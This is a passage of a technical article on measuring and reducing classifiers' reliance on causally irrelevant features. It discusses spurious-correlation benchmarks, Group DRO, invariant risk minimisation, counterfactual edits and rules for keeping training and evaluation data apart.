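CFKD had the highest worst-group accuracy on four of the nine datasets and the highest mean group accuracy on six. But unlike the other methods, it had help from a network trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert and judged the edited images. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers. DFR was at a disadvantage because on most datasets it had only 32 images to learn from, and the network it was correcting already classified nearly all of them correctly.

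All the methods except CFKD require a group label for each image. To find the groups automatically, Delzer and Bender used SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps. It worked almost perfectly on Squares but gave no usable groups for Blond, where it often sorted the images by background colour instead of gender. On symmetric Smiling, only 20% of the 30 images it assigned to one minority group belonged there. Even these results required people to inspect the clusters by eye, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who did not already know about the irrelevant feature could reproduce them.

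With SpRAy's groups for symmetric Smiling, RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy fell from 32.6% to 12.6%, as one would expect with wrong group labels, but Group DRO's rose from 4.8% to 40.8%. Delzer and Bender attribute such swings to the validation set. They chose the final version of each network by its accuracy on the validation groups, and accuracy on a group of two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

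Counterfactual edits would make better use of such a small dataset. Changing the watermark in all 200 validation images would give 200 pairs of original and edited images, so the flip rate would no longer depend on four unusual photographs. This requires a reliable edit, which is easy to make for a watermark but much harder for gender or follicle size.

### Which of two features a classifier learns

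In August 2026, researchers published a study of which feature language models learn when two features match the label perfectly in training. In one example, all the code in the training data was in Spanish and all the prose was in English. They tested the classifier on Spanish prose and English code to see whether it had learned to recognise the language or the code.

They repeated this with 37 features of text, including sentence length and complexity, capital letters, first-person writing and lying. They could build 663 of the 666 possible pairs, and they trained on each pair in both orientations (for example, Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose). In each of the resulting 1,326 contests, they fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model and trained probes on its internal activations.

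To score a contest between features $A$ and $B$, they averaged the classifier's log-odds in favour of $A$'s answer over the two combinations missing from the training data. A positive result means that the classifier mostly follows $A$. They then gave each feature a strength $s$, chosen so that

$$D_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B$$

where $D_{AB}$ is the result of the contest. Chess ratings work in a similar way. When they left out a pair and predicted its result from the strengths fitted to the others, they named the right winner for 92.4% of pairs under fine-tuning and 96.5% under probing. A feature's strength depends on the method, however, and the rankings from fine-tuning and probing were only moderately similar.

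Language was one of the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. For example, one classifier was trained on first-person passages that contained lies and third-person passages that were true. It confidently grouped a third-person passage with the true ones, although every sentence in it was false. A lie detector trained on data with an accidental pattern may therefore detect the pattern instead of lies. In a model with 27 billion parameters, fine-tuning strengthened all the safety-related features, especially harmfulness. Naming the intended feature in the prompt also helped under fine-tuning, but hardly affected the probes.

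A person designed the study's experiments, but an AI system carried out most of them, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, and are about 80% confident in the overall account. They worry most about the generated text, which they only spot-checked. They rate the work slightly below an interim report from a research training programme.

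A contest shows which of two features has more influence on the classifier, but not how much the classifier relies on the other one. Suppose $A$ contributes 6 to the log-odds and $B$ contributes 5, each towards the label it points to. When they point to different labels, the log-odds favour $A$'s label by 1. A second classifier, in which $A$ contributes 1 and $B$ nothing, gives the same result. But if someone takes a passage where the two features agree and changes $B$ to point to the other label, the first classifier's confidence falls from 0.99998 to 0.73, while the second's stays at 0.73. If $B$ is the irrelevant feature, the first classifier depends on it heavily even though $A$ wins the contest.

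### Benign and harmful features

The study's results fit the older idea that a spurious feature does damage only if it is easier to learn than the relevant one. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) call a spurious feature harmful for a model if breaking its correlation with the label would make the training task harder for that model, and benign otherwise.

One of their measures of difficulty is prediction depth. At each layer of a network, they classify an input by the labels of the training examples with the most similar activations. The prediction depth is the layer after which this classification no longer changes, so easy inputs have a low depth.

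To test the idea, they stacked two small pictures and trained a network to predict a label that matched both. They treated the top picture as spurious and the bottom one as relevant. After training, they blanked out the top picture. The numbers in brackets are average prediction depths:

| Top picture (spurious) | Bottom picture (relevant) | Accuracy with both | Accuracy with top blank |
|---|---|---|---|
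| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Digit (2.2) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 99.95% | 50.8% |
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Japanese character (5) | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Digit (2.2) | Japanese character (5) | 99.97% | 50.5% |
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Digit (2.2) | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Japanese character, one class marked with a white patch (1.1) | Digit (2.2) | 99.97% | 68.8% |

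Ordinary accuracy was about 99% or higher in every row. When the top picture was the easier one, blanking it reduced accuracy to about 50%, the level of guessing, in two of the three cases. In the third, accuracy after blanking varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 20 points.

The experiment supports the idea that networks rely more on easy features, but it does not show that they make no use of harder ones. A blank picture gives no evidence for either label. A network could keep its answer and its confidence when the aeroplane is blanked out, yet lose confidence or change its answer when the picture above the coat indicates the other label. Measuring reliance would require creating that conflict by replacing the aeroplane with a car.

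How easily a feature is learned also depends on the model. In another example from Murali and colleagues, a white patch appears on the left of even digits and on the right of odd ones. A network whose design makes it ignore position cannot use the patch, but an ordinary network learns to rely on it. The patch is causally irrelevant for both networks but harms only the ordinary one.

A classifier can rely on spurious features even when the relevant feature is easy to learn. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show this for easy tasks where one would expect classifiers to succeed. They trace it to two kinds of imbalance, geometric and statistical, that the spurious correlation creates in the training data.

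### Do causal features work better in new places?

A more basic objection is that using irrelevant features may be a good idea. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the common belief that predictors based on causes hold up better when conditions change. They took 16 prediction tasks from areas such as health, employment and education, each with data from several domains, such as different populations. For every task, they compared models trained on three sets of features:

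- **Causal:** features that almost certainly affect the outcome, with little chance that the outcome affects them.
- **Arguably causal:** the features above, plus those that plausibly affect the outcome.
- **All:** every available feature.

For diabetes, the causal set has 4 features, including education and former smoking. The second set adds features such as obesity and diet, for a total of 17. The full set has 25 and includes high blood pressure and heart disease, which diabetes makes more likely. In the terms used here, high blood pressure is causally irrelevant to the label, because treating it would not change whether the patient has diabetes. But it is useful evidence, like the surgical ink on a skin lesion.

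Models with all the features had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, in all 16 tasks, both in the original domains and in the new one. Nastl and Hardt also calculated the shift gap, which is the accuracy in the new domain minus the accuracy in the original ones. In 7 tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less with all the features than with only the causal ones. The causal set had a clear advantage in one task, hospital mortality, but only because its model predicted the most common outcome for everyone. Training methods designed to find causal relationships did no better than ordinary training on the arguably causal features.

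The causal sets were often very small. In two intensive-care tasks, they had 5 features out of 7,491, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the causal models did little more than predict the most common label. The comparison therefore reflects how much information each set contains as well as whether it is causal. Nastl and Hardt checked whether misclassifying a few features as causal or non-causal could explain the result, by adding or removing single features and by trying 500 random subsets per task. They found exceptions only in a task about whether students answer questions correctly, where removing the skill being tested, clearly a cause, improved accuracy in the new domain.

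Causally irrelevant features can improve prediction for at least two reasons. Nastl and Hardt point out that if the domains contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions, the best predictor in one is also the best in the others, even if it uses irrelevant features. Such features can also help when the causal ones are measured with error. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) shows that a linear predictor then gives weight to non-causal features. For example, high blood pressure may provide information missing from a badly recorded diet.

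### Reasons to care besides average accuracy

Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory behind causal prediction, whose guarantee concerns the worst case, when the other features may shift by any amount. They confirmed in simulations that causal features do better only after a strong shift. They argue that shifts in ordinary tabular data are rarely that strong, but they name two medical problems where causal methods may help: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals and predicting hospital deaths after a change of computer system.

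An average over domains can also hide a failure in one of them. Suppose a classifier that uses all features is right 95% of the time in nine hospitals and 50% of the time in a tenth, where the correlation fails, for an average of 90.5%. A classifier that uses only relevant features and is right 88% of the time everywhere has a lower average, but it is right much more often in the tenth hospital.

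Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, studied this choice for linear regression when a few labelled examples from the new domain are available. Someone has several candidate predictors, each using a set of features whose relation to the outcome may stay the same, and wants to find the best one. This is possible if the best candidate's expected error is lower than the others' by more than roughly

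$$\frac{\log(\text{number of candidates})}{\text{number of labelled examples}}$$

provided there is also enough suitable data from the original domain. If the difference is much smaller, no algorithm can reliably exploit the better candidate. Large shifts tend to create large differences, so causal knowledge is most useful when conditions change a lot.

Choosing the model with the best accuracy on familiar data can mean choosing one that is less accurate on unfamiliar data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), networks were trained to classify coloured digits, some of which had wrong labels. Among networks that also fitted the wrong labels, higher accuracy on data like the training set went with lower accuracy on data where the colours were less informative. This did not happen when the labels were correct or training stopped early.

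Dependence on irrelevant features also matters when the domain stays the same. Average accuracy does not show whether errors are concentrated among people with an unusual value of the irrelevant feature, such as patients with fluid around the lung and no chest tube. It also gives equal weight to errors that a reviewer would catch and confident errors that nobody checks. And if a feature is easy to change, people may change it on purpose. A seller who discovers that a classifier rates cheerful reviews as more helpful can add praise without adding information.

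## Using the measure as a diagnostic or as a training objective

If a team finds that a classifier's confident predictions depend heavily on causally irrelevant features, it will usually want to train one with less of this dependence. A good diagnostic can be a poor training objective, so adding the score to the training loss, which is the obvious method, may not work well.

When used as a diagnostic, the measure describes a fixed classifier, so it has to be accurate, but it may take hours to compute or need experts to check every edit. When the measure is a training objective, a program repeatedly computes its gradient, which shows how a tiny change in each of the classifier's parameters would change the measure, and adjusts the parameters accordingly. A useful objective therefore has to respond to tiny parameter changes and improve when they make the classifier's confident predictions depend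 less on causally irrelevant features.

The flip rate has no usable gradient. Suppose a new background lowers the probability of "waterbird" from 0.97 to 0.30. If a small parameter update raises the 0.30 to 0.31, the classifier has improved, but the prediction still flips, so the flip rate stays the same. Confident reliance does have a usable gradient, because the same update lowers it from 0.67 to 0.66. The normalised sensitivity ratio has a different problem: a linear predictor's weight cancels out of it, so training on the ratio would not push that weight down.

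Training on a rough score can still reduce a classifier's reliance on irrelevant features. Researchers can then test the trained classifier with a more accurate score.

### Why ordinary training learns shortcuts

With two classes, the usual loss for one example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives the correct label. Each example pushes the log-odds towards its label with a strength of $1 - p$. An example with $p = 0.99$ pushes with a strength of only 0.01, so it has almost no further effect on training.

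Suppose a network trained on Waterbirds learns the background first and gives a probability of 0.95 to whichever label matches it. Every image still pushes the network towards using the bird, but much more weakly than at the start, when every probability was 0.5:

| Images | Number | Total push at the start | Total push after learning the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird | 4,555 | 2,278 | 228 |
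| Background contradicts the bird | 240 | 120 | 228 |
| All | 4,795 | 2,398 | 456 |

The training signal that favours using the bird has fallen by 81%. Half of what remains comes from 240 images, which a large network can memorise individually without learning what a waterbird looks like.

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argue that networks keep relying on shortcuts because, once a shortcut lets them fit most examples confidently, the loss on those examples flattens and little gradient remains for learning the relevant features. When they measured gradients in a network learning to detect toxic online comments, the gradient from the majority soon almost vanished, while the gradient from the minority, toxic comments about Black people, started high and later decayed too.

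Li and colleagues compared this network with a generative classifier, which learns how probable each text is under each label and picks the label that makes the text most probable. Such a classifier has to model every word, so it cannot learn only the shortcut. Its gradients were similar for both groups and even rose slightly during training. Its worst-group accuracy was 61.4%, compared with 53.3% for the ordinary classifier, but its average accuracy was lower, at 79.8% compared with 90.6%. Training to predict text does not explain the gain. A network trained to predict both the label and the text, but without using the label to predict the text, had a worst-group accuracy of 35.4%, about the same as the 35.7% for a network trained to predict the label alone.

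The gradients are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it, because a generative classifier can always make a given text more probable, so its gradient never reaches zero, whether or not it is learning anything relevant. The advantage also depends on the data. In a simulation, a simple generative method did not use the shortcut when the relevant feature was very consistent within each class. When that feature varied more, the method had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ordinary training.

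### The main objectives

Several training methods try to restore the missing push or to penalise reliance directly. They need different information:

| Objective | Information needed |
|---|---|
| Group DRO | The group of every training example |
| Last-layer retraining | The groups of a smaller, held-out set |
| Invariant risk minimisation | The environment each example comes from |
| Penalty on explanations | A mask that marks the irrelevant part of each input |
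| Training on counterfactual edits | A way to change the feature without changing the label |

**Group DRO** replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, write it as

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y) \sim g}\big[L(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $g$ for a group. Suppose the 56 Waterbirds images of waterbirds on land have an average loss of 1.5, and every other group's loss is lower. Reducing that 1.5 to 0.5 would lower the average loss over all 4,795 images by only 0.012, but it would lower the group DRO objective by up to 1. The objective contains no term for reliance, so it pushes just as hard if the group is difficult because bushes hide the birds.

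**Last-layer retraining** treats the network as a feature extractor $\phi$ followed by a final layer $h$. It keeps $\phi$ fixed and trains only $h$, on a set $B$ in which every group is the same size:

$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y) \sim B}\big[L(h(\phi(x)), y)\big]$$

In $B$ the background no longer predicts the label, so using it does not improve the final layer's predictions. The method can help only if the extractor has already learned to represent the bird. Someone also has to supply the groups, unless they are built automatically, as in *UNMASK*, from the text patterns that pass its causal test.

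**Invariant risk minimisation** looks for a classifier that suits every environment at once. Its usual practical form adds a penalty for each environment $e$:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_e \Big[ R_e(f_\theta) + \lambda \Big( \frac{\partial R_e(w \cdot f_\theta)}{\partial w} \Big|_{w=1} \Big)^2 \Big]$$

Here $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, $f_\theta$ is the log-odds, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative shows whether multiplying all the log-odds by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in that environment.

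For example, suppose the background matches the label 95% of the time in one set of photographs and 50% of the time in another. A classifier that uses only the background does best overall by reporting a confidence of 0.725. The derivative is −0.22 in the first set, where the classifier should be more confident, and +0.22 in the second, where it should be less confident. A classifier that uses only the bird's shape, which matches the label 90% of the time in both sets, can report 0.9 everywhere and incur no penalty. As with calibration, the penalty works only if the background matches the label more often in one set than in the other.

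**A penalty on explanations** discourages the network from responding to the parts of the input that someone has marked as irrelevant. In a simple version, the loss for an image is

$$L(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_j m_j \Big( \frac{\partial f_{\hat{y}}(x)}{\partial x_j} \Big)^2$$

where $m_j$ is 1 for pixels outside the bird and 0 for pixels inside it. This version works badly for confident predictions, because softmax flattens out near 1. In the earlier example with two features, code the background as +1 for water and −1 for land. The gradient with respect to the background is 0.64 when the bird and the background disagree, and only 0.017 when they agree and the confidence is 0.994. Yet switching the background changes the probability by 0.673 in both cases. Penalising the gradient of the log-odds avoids this problem, but it still describes only small changes to the pixels, and a new background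 is a large one.

**Training on counterfactual edits** adds an edited version $x'$ of each example, with the same label. One can also penalise the difference between the two outputs:

$$L(f(x), y) + L(f(x'), y) + \lambda \, \big| f_y(x) - f_y(x') \big|$$

The third term is not enough by itself, because a classifier that always returned 0.5 would reduce it to zero. Of the five objectives, this one is the closest to confident reliance.

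### How a lower score can mislead

Once training has lowered a score, the score is no longer independent evidence about the classifier. A network trained on birds pasted in front of 50 forest photographs may learn to ignore those 50 forests, or forests in general, and still respond to beaches. Measuring it again with the same forests would give a score close to zero.

Training can also reduce confident reliance by lowering the classifier's confidence on the original image. The difference between 0.98 for the original image and 0.38 for the edited one shrinks if the second figure rises or if the first falls. If the first falls below the threshold, the image no longer counts toward the measure.

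Suppose a classifier is confident about 1,000 photographs at a threshold of 0.9. For 600 of them, its confidence is 0.95, and a new background lowers it by 0.05. For the other 400, its confidence is 0.98, and a new background lowers it to 0.38, which changes the predicted class. Training then reduces the confidence for these 400 from 0.98 to 0.89 and changes nothing else:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
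| Confident reliance | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Coverage | 100% | 60% |
| Average change over the same 1,000 photographs | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Flip rate over the same 1,000 photographs | 40% | 40% |

If all the predictions are correct, this raises the average loss by 0.04 and lowers the penalty by 0.22. With $\lambda = 1$, the total falls by 0.18, so training favours the change.

Comparing the two classifiers at a fixed coverage does not solve the problem. The 600 most confident predictions include all 400 fragile ones before training and none of them afterwards, so the score falls from 0.42 to 0.05. The third and fourth rows of the table are more informative because they cover the photographs the original classifier was confident about, regardless of the new one's confidence.

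The deployed system may still be safer, since the 400 fragile predictions now go to a reviewer. But that gain comes from more human work, not from a classifier that depends less on the background.

Penalties on confidence also have legitimate uses. Ye and colleagues use one to train a network that reports its own uncertainty. The network produces a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each of $K$ classes, and the uncertainty is

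$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_k (e_k + 1)}$$

With two classes, evidence of 8 for one and 0 for the other gives a probability of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.2. The first training step uses a loss that includes a penalty on strong evidence for any class, and a later retraining step uses the uncertainty to weight the examples that the network gets wrong. During the first step, confident reliance on irrelevant features could fall simply because the network becomes less confident.

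Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, avoid one of these traps by choosing the confident examples before they retrain. They take held-out examples on which the original network is confident, because a network may have memorised its training data. They then look for a part of the network's internal representation that, by itself, leads to the same prediction for examples of different classes. Finally, they retrain the last layer to minimise a multiple of

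$$\frac{\text{loss on the full representation}}{\text{loss on the shortcut part alone}}$$

An example stays in this calculation even if the network becomes less confident about it. But the ratio can fall even if ordinary predictions get worse. If the loss in the numerator rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the loss in the denominator rises from 0.2 to 2, the ratio drops from 1 to 0.2. The last layer may also keep using shortcuts that the search did not find, so a large loss on the shortcut part does not show that the network has stopped using shortcuts.

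### One transformation as test and as training data

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* introduced the Rubber Ruler Test, which shows what happens when the same kind of edit is used for both diagnosis and training. The task is to predict which of two search algorithms will find the lower value of an unknown mathematical function. The predictor's input is 59 features of the function, calculated from 500 sampled points.

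Some search algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so they behave exactly the same when the scale of those values is stretched or squeezed without changing their order. The researchers confirmed this by rerunning two such algorithms on the stretched functions. None of the 14,880 runs on each stretched test set gave a different result. The edit therefore keeps the correct answer, which is hard to guarantee for edits to photographs or text.

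The predictor's output still changed. Its $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A predictor limited to the 36 features that stretching cannot affect scored 0.45 on both versions. The first predictor also had those 36 features but had learned to rely on the others.

The researchers then added a stretched copy of each of the 2,400 training functions. To test the result, they used four kinds of stretching that had not appeared in training, such as power functions and chains of straight lines. The last column of the table gives the average absolute change in the prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1:

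| Features calculated from | Stretched copies in training | $R^2$, original functions | $R^2$, stretched functions | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | No | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.189 |
| Values | Yes | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.086 |
| Values and ranks | No | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.186 |
| Values and ranks | Yes | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.053 |
| Ranks only | No | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 |

The extra training data reduced the reliance by more than half, even for new kinds of stretching, but did not eliminate it. Adding 2,400 new functions without stretching did not help, so the gain came from the edits, not the larger training set. Calculating the features from ranks eliminated the reliance, because ranks contain no information about scale. All three remedies lowered the score on the original functions, where the irrelevant information had been useful.

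Adding stretched copies to the training data lowered $R^2$ on the original functions most, by 0.31, where the edit was not valid. Two other algorithms in the study use the values themselves, so changing the scale can change which of them wins. A predictor given only ranks cannot detect that change. Its training data therefore contained pairs of identical inputs with different correct answers, and its $R^2$ on the original functions fell from 0.63 to 0.33. For predictors given the values, adding stretched copies lowered $R^2$ by between 0.06 and 0.11.

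The same pair of algorithms also shows how a predictor can learn to recognise an edit. Each stretched copy had been rescaled and then unevenly stretched. Rescaling alone affects which algorithm wins, but the standard data preparation completely removes its effect on the input. After training on the copies, the predictor that used values had an $R^2$ of 0.27 on functions with both changes and −0.43 on functions with the rescaling alone. It had apparently learned to treat stretching as a sign that the answer was different.

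An image classifier could similarly learn to recognize edited pictures by the traces an image generator leaves in them. It might then ignore the background in those pictures but still use it in ordinary photographs. Passing the unedited training images through the same generator would make the two kinds of image harder to tell apart.

The task is regression, so it has no predicted class or confidence threshold. The results apply to reliance on causally irrelevant features in general, and they don't show whether training on edits would affect confident predictions in the same way.

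### Overconfidence in the middle of a network

A different approach starts from confidence and does not edit anything. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, trained a linear probe on each of a network's intermediate layers to predict the label. They measured confidence at a layer by how far the probe's outputs were from 0.5:

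$$C = \sum_x \big| f_{\text{probe}}(x) - 0.5 \big|$$

Researchers trained one network on ordinary chest X-rays to detect a collapsed lung, and others on X-rays with a planted shortcut. The shortcut was either faint noise over the whole image or a small square in a fixed or random place. The networks trained with shortcuts were more confident at their intermediate layers than the network trained without them. The extra confidence appeared in the earliest layers for noise and mostly in later layers for squares.

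To turn this observation into a training signal, Boland and colleagues first trained a "teacher" network on a fifth of the data, without the shortcut. They then trained a "student" on the rest, with the shortcut, and added a penalty for differences between the two networks' probes:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(f(x), y) + \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_i^{\text{student}} \,\|\, p_i^{\text{teacher}}\big)$$

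The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. The sum covers the chosen layers and the final output.

They also tried a version without a teacher, which simply pulled every probe towards equal probabilities for the two classes. This comes close to the experiment one would want, because it penalises a confidence score and then checks the network by a separate measure. That measure was the gap between the shares of diseased patients the network detected when the shortcut agreed with the diagnosis and when it contradicted it. The shortcut had matched the diagnosis perfectly in training, and the skin images came from a second dataset:

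| Images and shortcut | Gap: ordinary | Gap: confidence penalty | Gap: teacher | AUROC: ordinary | AUROC: confidence penalty | AUROC: teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, noise | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Chest, fixed square | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Chest, random square | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Skin, noise | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
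| Skin, fixed square | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Skin, random square | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Penalising confidence greatly reduced the gap in every case and improved the ranking of patients, so it did more than hide the problem. But the method with the smaller gap did not always rank patients better. For noise, the confidence penalty gave a slightly smaller gap than the teacher on both datasets but a lower AUROC. The gap can also be large when a network has not learned a shortcut. A network trained on clean skin images had a gap of 0.41 when tested with noise, presumably because the noise damaged details that the network needed.

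The teacher's advantage depends on clean data. When the noise or the fixed square appeared in as few as 5% of the teacher's images of diseased patients, the student became noticeably worse. The random square did little harm even at 15%.

The choice of validation data affected the diagnostic's results. Training stopped when the loss on the validation set had not improved for 15 passes through the training data. In the main experiments, the shortcut was equally common among healthy and diseased patients in the validation set, and the larger network, DenseNet-121, showed much weaker signs of overconfidence than the smaller ResNet-18. When the shortcut was correlated with disease as strongly in the validation set as in the training set, the signs of overconfidence were much stronger, even in DenseNet-121.

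Boland and colleagues suggest that early stopping on balanced validation data ended the training before the larger network came to depend fully on the shortcut. Comparing the overconfidence of two networks is therefore misleading if their validation sets differ. The most worrying case is a hospital whose validation data share the shortcut, because early stopping then doesn't prevent the network from depending on it, and good validation results don't reveal the dependence.

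### Rules for measuring and training together

A team can use confident reliance to guide training and still measure it honestly afterwards, if it keeps the two jobs apart:

1. **Use separate data.** The photographs that train the classifier, those that decide when to stop or how large $\lambda$ should be, and those that supply the final figure should be three different sets. All pictures of one animal or patient belong in the same set. Even choosing between finished models uses up a test set. The Rubber Ruler Test recommends the type of feature that scores best on the stretched functions, and its developers warn that this best score can be too optimistic.

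2. **Keep some edits for the final test.** If training uses pasted forests, the test should include beaches, generated backgrounds and, where possible, real photographs of waterbirds on land. New versions of the same edit are a weaker check than a different kind of change. The four new kinds of stretching all preserved the order of the values. When the researchers instead left out a whole function from training and predicted the results for it, $R^2$ was negative in every condition, with or without stretched copies.

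3. **Report coverage beside reliance.** The report should give both before and after training, at the same threshold. It should also follow the inputs about which the original classifier was confident, and give the average change and the flip rate for all of them. Inputs about which only the new classifier is confident need a separate figure, because the original set leaves them out.

4. **Show what the change cost.** Accuracy on the original data may fall because the classifier has given up useful but irrelevant information, as it did with the stretched functions. It may also fall because some edits changed the correct label. Having people label a sample of the training edits helps to tell these apart, and it is best to do so before training, while the edits can still be repaired.
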